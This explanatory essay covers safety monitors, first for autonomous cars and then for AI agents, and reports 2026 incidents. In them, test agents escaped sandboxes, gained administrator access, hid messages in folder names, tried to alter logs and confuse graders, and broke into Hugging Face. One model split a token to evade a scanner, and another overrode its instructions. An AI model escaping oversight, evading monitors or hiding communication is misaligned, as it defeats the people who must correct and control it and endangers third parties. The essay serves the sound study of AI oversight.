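The monitor's perception should be simpler than the controller's so that engineers can verify it, but simpler perception is usually less precise. *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation* (Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević) shows how this leads to nuisance trips. Its monitor uses sensor data to work out the free space, the area where the car can drive without hitting anything, and approves a planned path only if all of it lies inside that space. Suppose the controller plans to pass a parked van with a gap of 80 centimetres, but the monitor locates objects less precisely and so requires a margin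 of one metre. The monitor then rejects a safe path, and if it responds by braking hard, it may cause a rear-end collision.

Their solution is to send the monitor's map to the controller, which then plans only within the area that both maps show as free:

free space for planning = controller's free space ∩ monitor's free space

In the example, the controller would move over a little and pass the van with a gap of just over a metre. Any path inside the shared area is also inside the monitor's own free space, so the monitor approves it. A faulty monitor can only reduce the space available to the controller, so its errors cannot lead a working controller into an obstacle. Mehmed and colleagues checked the design with a model checker, a program that tests whether a property holds in every reachable state of a mathematical model, assuming that only one unit fails at a time.

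The car drives more cautiously as a result, and a badly wrong map from the monitor could leave the controller without a permitted path. The proof by Mehmed and colleagues also covers only needless rejections, not missed faults. If both maps omit a pedestrian, a path through her lies in the shared area.

Another option is to monitor the network directly, which does not require a second map of the road. Bloomfield and colleagues describe three kinds of check, which they call guards:

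- An environment guard detects conditions unlike those in the training data, such as fog or darkness.
- A health guard looks for signs that the network is unreliable on this input, for example by making small changes to the input and counting how often the answer stays the same.
- A behaviour guard is a limit check on the output.

Developers can also train a network to output a confidence value, which can serve as an environment guard. This value is not a probability, so they have to find a suitable threshold by testing and repeat the tests whenever the network changes. The health guard can be wrong too, because a network may misclassify an unfamiliar object the same way even when the image changes slightly. The behaviour guard, like any limit check, misses wrong commands that stay within the limits. Checking against an accurate map of the surroundings would catch many of these errors, but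 nobody can yet assure the accuracy of such a map.

Several detectors together can do better than one. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent detectors are each right 90 percent of the time, a majority vote is right 99.1 percent of the time. They add that detectors are unlikely to be fully independent. If none of the training sets contained a certain kind of object, all five detectors may miss it, and the majority vote will then be wrong too.

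### A working version on one chip

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, built the design and tried it on two machines. They used a hypervisor, a small program that divides one computer's hardware between separate operating systems, to create two isolated domains on one chip. The "rich" domain runs the neural network on Linux, and the researchers treat everything in it as untrustworthy. The "safe" domain runs the monitor and a simple backup controller. Only the safe domain can operate the motors, so the network's output is only a proposed command. Three of the seven authors hold shares in the company that makes the hypervisor.

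The first machine is a pendulum that has to balance upright on the end of a rotating arm. The monitor combines the two angles and their rates of change, written together as x, into a single number:

instability = xᵀPx

The researchers computed the matrix P in advance from the behaviour of the backup controller. The number is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup can certainly recover it. The monitor switches to the backup at 1 and returns control to the network only when the number falls to 0.1, which prevents rapid switching back and forth. It also switches to the backup if the network's answer is late. When the researchers pushed the pendulum, the network drove it towards instability, the monitor switched, and the backup restored the balance.

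The controller has to act every 4 milliseconds. Over 10,000 measurements, the round trip to the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, so the slowest answer arrived with about 0.02 milliseconds to spare. If an answer had arrived late, the backup would have taken control. A slow network therefore reduces performance but not safety.

Nesti and colleagues also simplified the strict rule, which requires checking where the next command would lead. Their monitor checks only the current state. They justify this by pointing to the tight timing and to their estimate of the recoverable region, which is much smaller than the real one. In simulations that varied the model's parameters by 5 percent, they found no state inside the estimate from which the backup failed to recover. They accept that other designs should make the full check.

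The second machine is a small four-wheeled rover that drives itself along a corridor about 20 metres long. Its lidar measures distances with laser pulses. The safe domain reduces the lidar's data to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to each side. As the rover approaches an obstacle, the monitor limits its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stops it until a person allows it to continue.

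The researchers drove the rover towards a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second, and the monitor stopped it in time. They threw a cardboard box in front of it, and the monitor ordered a stop within one lidar cycle of 100 milliseconds. At the network's normal limit of 1 metre per second, the rover moves at most 10 centimetres in that time. Then they simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover weaved, the monitor slowed it near the walls, and the rover reached the end without an emergency stop. They recorded no missed obstacles or false alarms.

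The results are encouraging for a machine whose only hazard is hitting something nearby. But the network and the monitor use the same lidar distances, so neither can detect a glass door if the laser passes through it. The researchers recommend a separate check for sensor faults but did not build one.

The side distances have a less obvious weakness. The corridor is only about two metres wide, so the researchers made the side zones small to avoid needless stops. They argue that small zones are enough because the network cannot command more than 1 metre per second. The monitor's limits therefore depend on the network's speed limit, even though the monitor is meant to protect against a faulty network. The simulated attack removed that speed limit. The rover got through that run, but one run is weak evidence that the side zones are large enough at the higher speed.

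### What happens when the controller keeps learning

Manufacturers keep training their networks after the first release. It would be convenient if they could test the monitor once and go on using the result. The crash rate would then be

crashes per km = controller's crashes per km × (1 − coverage)

where coverage is the share of the controller's crashes that the monitor prevents. If coverage stayed the same, any improvement in the controller would make the car safer by the same proportion.

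Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether coverage stays the same. They trained a neural network to drive in CARLA, a driving simulator, and saved five versions of it at successive stages of training. They used the same monitor with every version. It ran conventional software and had a simulated lidar that the network did not use. It tracked objects ahead and braked hard if the car was about to hit one.

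Each version drove the same 2,400 trips, which combined 150 starting points with four levels of traffic and four random variations. The experiment had two stages:

1. The network drove alone until it crashed or arrived, and the simulator recorded every action.
2. The simulator replayed the same trip with the monitor running. Emergency braking became available only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash, so the monitor could not change the earlier part of the trip.

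A crash counted as prevented by the monitor if the car avoided it in the replay. The table averages their results over the four traffic levels.

| Version of the network | Crashes per km, network alone | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 73% | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 75% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 70% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 70% | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 58% | 0.17 |

The monitor made every version safer. The fifth version drove best on its own, but with the monitor it crashed more often than the second. Using the coverage measured on the second version to predict the fifth version's crash rate with the monitor would have given 0.107 crashes per kilometre, 39 percent below the simulated rate of 0.174.

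The gap was widest with twice the usual number of vehicles on the road. Over 10,000 kilometres, the results correspond to these numbers:

| | Version 2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes by the network alone | 6,900 | 5,100 |
| Crashes the monitor prevents | 5,175 | 3,060 |
| Crashes that still happen | 1,725 | 2,040 |

Terrosi and colleagues explain that training taught the network to handle many of the situations in which the monitor used to step in, and that the situations that remained were harder for the monitor. This accounts for the fall in coverage but not the rise in the last row. If training had only removed crashes, the number that the monitor could not prevent would have stayed the same or fallen. Unless the rise is due to chance, the fifth version also made new mistakes that the monitor could not correct.

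The experiment shows that the effect can happen but does not measure how often it does. Even at its best, the simulated car crashed every few kilometres. All five versions came from a single training run, and the tables give no margins of error. The set-up did not allow the monitor to cause a crash, although it raised false alarms in 0.4 to 1 percent of simulation steps. At ten steps a second, that averages one every 10 to 25 seconds, though they may come in clusters. On a real road, braking that often would itself be dangerous.

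Terrosi and colleagues conclude that a manufacturer must test the controller and the monitor together after every change to the network, which is much more work than testing each once. They also ask whether training the network on the monitor's alarms would make the problem worse. It might, because the network would learn to avoid the situations that the monitor can detect. Mehmed and colleagues' proposal to send the monitor's map to the controller raises a similar question if the controller keeps learning while it uses the map.

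A perfect monitor would not have this problem, since its coverage is complete whatever the controller does. The monitor in the experiment was plainly imperfect, so it does not lower Littlewood and Rushby's bound on the system's probability of failure.

### Do simple monitors cover enough?

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a safety argument cannot rest on a monitor that uses machine learning for perception. They compare eight ways of arranging controllers and monitors, and strong assurance is possible only in the four that include a conventional backup monitor, which uses no machine learning for perception or action.

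They borrow their preferred arrangement from nuclear power. A plant has an ordinary control system, a limitation system that keeps the plant within safe bounds without shutting it down, and a shutdown system that engineers have verified to a high standard. In a car, the main learned controller would drive, a second learned system would focus on safety, and a conventional emergency system would be the backup. The second system doesn't need strong assurance, because its job is to make emergency stops rare enough for passengers to accept.

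Their example is a cardboard box in the road. The main controller recognises it as a box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency system detects only an unidentified obstacle and would brake hard at the last moment. The second system, which also cannot identify the object, changes lanes early to be safe, so the emergency system never has to act.

The main objection, which Bloomfield and Rushby raise themselves, is that a simple emergency system covers too few of the dangers. They cite a count, used by Mehmed and colleagues in other work, that sorts 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions. Tests by the American Automobile Association found that current emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing against sideways collisions at intersections. Some harm involves no collision. For example,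 San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency services.

This objection is strong because even a thoroughly verified monitor cannot stop failures it cannot detect. Adding simple checks would cover more cases but also cause more false alarms and sudden stops.

Bloomfield and Rushby also describe a counter-argument. Accidents begin in many ways, but in the last second before a collision a car can do little except brake or swerve. A monitor may not need to recognise all 37 categories if it can detect that something is in the way and choose the right response. This is plausible for collisions, but choosing between braking and swerving requires knowing what is beside and behind the car, so the perception problem remains. The argument also does not apply to failures that involve no collision, such as a robotaxi blocking a fire engine.

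Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several backup monitors, each for a narrow set of conditions. In slow traffic, a forward radar could trigger emergency braking. On a motorway, cameras with conventional image processing could look further ahead and reduce the speed. A selector would detect the current conditions and choose the monitor. Each monitor would cause fewer false alarms because it would cover fewer conditions, but all of them would depend on the selector. If it mistook a motorway for a traffic jam, it would choose a monitor unsuited to the conditions, even if that monitor worked correctly. Bloomfield and Rushby think the selector's task is simple enough to verify, perhaps without machine learning, but they have not built one.

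A more reliable solution is to change what the vehicle has to do. A drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a marked block of airspace needs only conventional systems: a navigation system as its monitor and a guidance system to turn it back. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest the same approach for a driverless shuttle bus, which could run on its own track instead of sharing the road. The monitor would no longer need to identify pedestrians and cyclists, although the operator would have to build the track and keep people off it.

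## Does the design work for AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. The model is a neural network that developers train on huge amounts of text until it can produce useful text itself, including computer commands. Tools can let it run programs, edit files, send messages and read web pages. The result of each action goes back into the model, which then produces the next action, and this loop can run for days without a person stepping in. The agent corresponds to the brake controller, and the monitor is whatever checks the agent's actions and can stop them.

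An antilock monitor has five advantages: a clear rule for what counts as a fault, a known safe state, wrongful actions that can soon be reversed, a known time to react, and a controller that does not adapt to the monitor. A monitor for AI agents lacks some of these entirely and has others only in certain settings.

### Two weeks between an alarm and a break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. The sandboxes could fetch software from an internal server that ran a program called Artifactory, and that server could reach the internet. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives the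 sequence:

- 26 May: Agents in training reach the internet through the server. An internal team notices such activity around this time, but its significance does not reach the people who handle the later alarms.
- 26–27 June: Agents gain administrator rights on the server. A security tool raises an alarm about a scan of the internal network. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advise that stopping the run is not required.
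- 4–5 July: The agents' traffic crashes the server. OpenAI takes it offline, revokes the agents' credentials and closes the known holes.
- 7–9 July: The tests resume, and agents find another way out.
- 11–13 July: Agents combine login credentials that people had left exposed online with unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, and break into its production systems.
- 19–20 July: Another alarm leads OpenAI to investigate, link its agents to the break-in and stop the tests.

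The agents were looking for the test's answers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most agents already had the right answer but kept going because they had read that the grader also checked the method. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check the method, so the break-in did not help them.

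The alarm on 27 June detected the activity two weeks before the break-in, and people traced it to the right test. But unlike Rockwell's monitor, which opens its switch without human approval, the alarm could not stop anything itself, and the staff who could stop the run let it continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this kind of inaction among several missed warnings. Stopping that run might not have been enough, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped after OpenAI had repaired the server and restarted the tests.

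### What counts as a fault?

A program can check for faults that are easy to define, such as an agent using the internet when it is not supposed to, but other faults appear only over a series of steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on one problem for very long periods. The model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from an evaluation server, and a scanner blocked the request because it contained an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. Each step looked acceptable on its own, so OpenAI now monitors the whole sequence.

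The scanner searched for a particular string of text, which is easy to disguise. A check on the evaluation server that refused the token from this agent would be as robust as Rockwell's check at the valve, because the agent must present the whole token to the server.

Many faults have no such checkpoint. OpenAI's incident report notes that developers sometimes want an agent to find a hidden shortcut, which makes the boundary hard to draw. In another case, OpenAI told the long-running model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The public benchmark it was working on came with instructions to submit results on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. A person can easily tell which instruction should have taken priority, but whoever writes a fixed rule has to anticipate the conflict.

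Companies therefore use other AI models as monitors, which gives up the simplicity that made the antilock monitor easy to trust. Littlewood and Rushby's bound is useful only when the monitor is probably perfect, and nobody can credibly claim that for a language model. Such a monitor may still catch many errors, but only testing can show how many.

### Stopping an agent and cleaning up

Stopping an agent in a sealed test loses time and computing power but endangers nobody, so it is about as good a safe state as reverting to the base brakes. OpenAI's monitor for long-running models can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

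Stopping an agent does not undo the changes it has already made. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. The next day, OpenAI's responders shut down six groups of programs that agents had started, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. The safe state for an agent therefore has to include restoring the system around it.

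Some agents also do work that others depend on. If an agent defends a company's network and the monitor shuts it off during an attack, the network is left undefended. As with brake-by-wire, someone has to build a fallback in advance.

### Taking an action back

The long-running model took about an hour to find a hole in its sandbox and post its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method. Six successive record entries cite it, including one by a model from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The method was a harmless improvement to the training of a small model. If the submission had contained a password or a customer's data, closing it would not have undone the leak either.

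After the break-in, Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials, but it could not recall the four private code repositories that agents had downloaded. The check has to come before the action for messages, payments and deletions, as it does for a dose of morphine.

OpenAI has such a check in Codex, its coding tool. In "auto-review" mode, a second model examines each action that requires elevated permissions before it runs, and blocks risky ones or asks the user. This works much like Rockwell's enable switch, because an action needs both the agent's command and separate permission. OpenAI reports that, in preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each July run it tested. The reviewer was off during the original runs because they were meant to measure what the models could do without safeguards. Flagging most dangerous actions may also not be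 enough when a single missed one cannot be undone.

### How long is there to react?

The time between fault and harm is a fraction of a second for brakes. For agents it ranges from seconds to weeks.

OpenAI's rules since August aim to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags a concern. If it is a serious one, the staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. A reviewing model checks training runs at the end of each turn, one stretch of an agent's work, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the company is moving to intervals of at most 30 minutes. If every step took its full allowance, the total would be

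30 + 30 + 30 = 90 minutes

A 90-minute process would have been fast enough in July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity with its new monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The GitHub submission is a harder case because the model spent an hour searching for a hole but would have needed only seconds to post through it. A 90-minute process could stop that only if the monitor flagged the search near its start and people reacted faster than the rules require.

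The replay is also a favourable test, because OpenAI had studied the incident closely before running it. A new incident in September is better evidence. During training, a model used a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, to reach the live internet. Business Today reports that the monitor flagged the connection within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. The monitor did not prevent the connection, so it would not have stopped an action that did its damage in the first minute.

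### A controller that adapts

Unlike an antilock program, an agent can change its approach during a task, as the model with the split token did after the scanner blocked it. Reinforcement learning can also change an agent, because a program scores the model's attempts and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied it and received a high score. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings for such flaws increasingly often during one of the training runs behind the July model.

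Penalising a model in training for everything a monitor catches can favour misbehaviour that the monitor misses. OpenAI's guidelines from September therefore say that automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Otherwise the model might learn to leave incriminating reasoning out, and monitors that read the chain of thought would lose their best source of information.

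The July agents also tried to mislead the programs that graded them. Some tried to erase or alter their own records, and some printed text intended to confuse the grader. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately read, so the logs passed this part of the separation test. But other agents gained full administrator rights over one of OpenAI's research clusters, a group of linked computers, and could probably have disabled a monitor that ran only there. Researchers in AI control study how to supervise models that may deliberately try to get past their monitors.

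### The case for many lines of defence

Supporters of monitoring accept that no single check on an agent will be as reliable as the one on a brake valve. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, named after the rails that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter, argues for many largely independent checks. The essay assumes that developers will not soon understand models well enough to predict whether a given training method produces a safe one. It proposes that they catch and correct failures instead:

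1. Train the model, and audit it at several points with different methods, such as examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour.
2. If an audit finds a warning sign, look for the likely cause.
3. Go back to a point in training before the problem, change the method and train again.
4. Repeat until the warning signs stop, then release the model gradually and keep monitoring it.

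According to the essay, half a dozen such methods, each built to a high standard, should be enough for systems of about human ability. To avoid detection, a dangerous model would have to keep its intentions out of both its internal workings and its written reasoning, and tell real opportunities from tests. Most of these checks act between versions of a model, whereas an antilock monitor acts while the car is braking.

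According to the essay, repeated testing weakens the tests. If a dangerous model has a 1 percent chance of passing every audit, and each retraining produces another dangerous model, the chance that one gets through is about 5 percent after 5 attempts and 40 percent after 50. If the chance of passing were 1 in 100,000, the risk would be only about 1 percent after a thousand attempts. The essay suggests that excellent checks might survive thousands of rounds, while a set of two or three checks could fail after a handful. It also suggests that the approach will probably break down once models are far better than people at reasoning about safety.

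Another proposal is for regulators to require providers of widely used AI systems to prepare and test a fallback before they need it, as hospitals must have backup power. If a provider found that it could no longer trust a model defending its customers' networks, it would switch those customers to an older, weaker model and put human experts on call. Services that cannot tolerate even a few seconds' interruption would need the replacement running on standby. The main weakness is common-cause failure, because a malicious prompt that works on the new model may also work on the old one. After several generations of models, the last one that everyone trusts may be too weak for the job.

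The Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities that AI scientists from many countries drew up in 2025, includes monitoring AI systems and intervening after their release as one of its three areas.

### When the layers do not multiply

The objection to using this design for AI agents is that redundancy works best against faults that are mostly random and independent. Knight and Leveson's programs failed together far more often than chance would predict, even though none of them was searching for weak points. A capable agent can search for weak points and keep what it gains from each partial success, so the risk can't be calculated as if the failures were independent.

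Suppose an agent must get past six barriers to do something harmful, and each attempt at a barrier has a 1 in 10 chance of success. If the agent had to get past all six in a single attempt, it would succeed once in a million times. But an agent that keeps its progress can work on the barriers one at a time, and needs about ten attempts at each, or 60 in all.

A monitor that halts the agent can restore the advantage. Let p be the chance that an attempt gets past a barrier, d the chance that a failed attempt leads somebody or something to stop the agent for good, and n the number of barriers. Each attempt passes, or fails and ends the run, or fails unnoticed, in which case the agent tries again. The chance of getting through everything is

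P = ( p / (p + (1 − p) × d) )ⁿ

| Failed attempts that lead to a stop | Chance of passing all six barriers |
|---|---|
| None | Certain, given enough time |
| 1% | 60% |
| 10% | 2% |
| 50% | 1 in 28,000 |
| All | 1 in a million |

The model is simple and treats attempts as independent, so it probably overstates how well the barriers work. OpenAI's incident report says that agents facing several independent controls must get past all of them at once, but that is true only in the last row. An alarm that nobody acts on, like the one on 27 June, belongs in the first row, no matter how accurate it is.

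The July agents also kept progress beyond a single run by leaving notes on the Artifactory server, so agents working on separate tasks could use each other's discoveries. OpenAI's repairs in early July wiped these notes, but by 8 July agents had rebuilt the message board by hiding text in folder names. The barriers also shared parts. The same server supplied the software, carried the messages and provided the route to the internet, and many runs used the same credential for it.

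### What fixed limits can still do

A monitor does not have to predict how an agent will misbehave if it can block the harm. A spending cap works whether the agent tries to exceed it because of a mistake, a malicious prompt or a deliberate plan. The Simplex proof also covers agents if the checker works, the agent cannot alter it, and somebody has described the allowed states correctly.

OpenAI has moved in this direction. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the responsible approach is to train the company's most advanced models with no live internet access. Checking that a model has no internet access is far easier than checking that it has no bad intentions. Sandboxes, virtual machines and a network boundary around the whole cluster enforce the restriction, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out.

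The record on enforcing it is mixed. Internet access was forbidden in both the July and September incidents, but agents got out anyway, first through the software server and then through the DNS misconfiguration. The failure was specified correctly, but the boundary had openings that its designers did not know about. Engineers can at least find and close such openings, and after July OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research sandboxes altogether.

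A sealed boundary does not stop harm that passes through permitted channels. If an agent writes a program with a hidden flaw and a person installs it, neither has broken a rule about network access. Many useful agents also need the internet to do their work. OpenAI says it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and more on the model's own behaviour and system-level controls once the model has wider access. The reply is therefore strongest for models in training.

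### Which measures can halt an action?

The table sorts the measures that OpenAI used or proposed in 2026 by what they can stop. The descriptions come mainly from the company.

| Measure | Can it halt an action? |
|---|---|
| Security alarm of 27 June | No, staff had to decide |
| Session monitor for the long-running model | Yes, it can pause the session, and the user can resume it |
| Auto-review in Codex | Yes, before the action runs |
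| Monitoring of training and tests since August | Through people, who are expected to pause if they cannot rule out danger |
| Automatic shutdown if staff do not respond | Yes, but OpenAI was still building it in August |
| Automatic pause of a training run, proposed in September | Yes, if a developer adopts it |
| Tamper-proof records of what agents did | No, they help investigators afterwards |

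Under the August rule, staff are supposed to stop an activity unless they can show that the alarm is false, whereas in June they let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. The rule still depends on people following it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the rule covered training and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July incident. Monitoring added an estimated 20 percent to the computing power needed for the activity it covered. Before July, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run that used tools.

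In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described the system in more detail. Classifiers called activation probes, which take little compute, look for suspicious patterns inside the model. A reviewing model then reads the agent's reasoning and actions, and an investigating agent examines anything that still looks wrong before the system alerts a person. NDTV Profit adds that the reviewer also gets a random 5 percent of the activity that the probes let through. If the system samples each step separately, the reviewer has a 40 percent chance of seeing at least one step of a 10-step plan that the probes miss, and a 92 percent chance for a 50-step plan. But seeing one step may not help if each looks harmless on its own. Training runs for the most advanced models go straight to the reviewer.

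OpenAI also tested the session monitor for its long-running model by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more than the earlier safeguards, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. One missed command would have ended every process the model had permission to end on that machine, but it did no damage because it timed out. The low rating makes sense if the machine held nothing important, but the same command on a busy server would be a serious fault.

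The most forceful halts in 2026 were management decisions rather than automatic shutoffs. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the July incident. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that after the September incident, the company paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October. These pauses gave engineers time to repair the safeguards.

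OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, also says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before each major training run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. A safety case can keep a run from starting or continuing, but it cannot stop an individual action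 during the run.

### Evaluators from outside

All of these monitors belong to the company whose models they watch. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. An internal advisory group could also conduct a review, and a committee of its foundation's board provided oversight. The reviewers have some distance from the developers, much as Uber's safety department did after the Tempe crash, but they still work within the same organisation.

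Outsiders have so far worked mainly as auditors. After the July incident, OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings. METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, investigated the agents' behaviour and published their own report. These reviews could explain what had happened, but they came too late to prevent the damage.

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Evaluators with daily access could read alarms as they arrive. They could also check a safety case before training continues, as the expert group that the NTSB recommended for Arizona would have checked plans for testing self-driving cars.

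Access alone would not have changed the outcome in June, because OpenAI's own staff had the alarm and knew which test had caused it. An evaluator would have needed the power to stop the run, or a rule that obliged someone else to stop it. The August rule could provide this without giving outsiders technical controls. If staff needed the evaluator's agreement to dismiss a serious alarm as false, the activity would stop by default whenever the two disagreed. The evaluator would then be responsible for some nuisance trips, and a company under pressure to finish a training run would have a reason to choose evaluators who agreed quickly.
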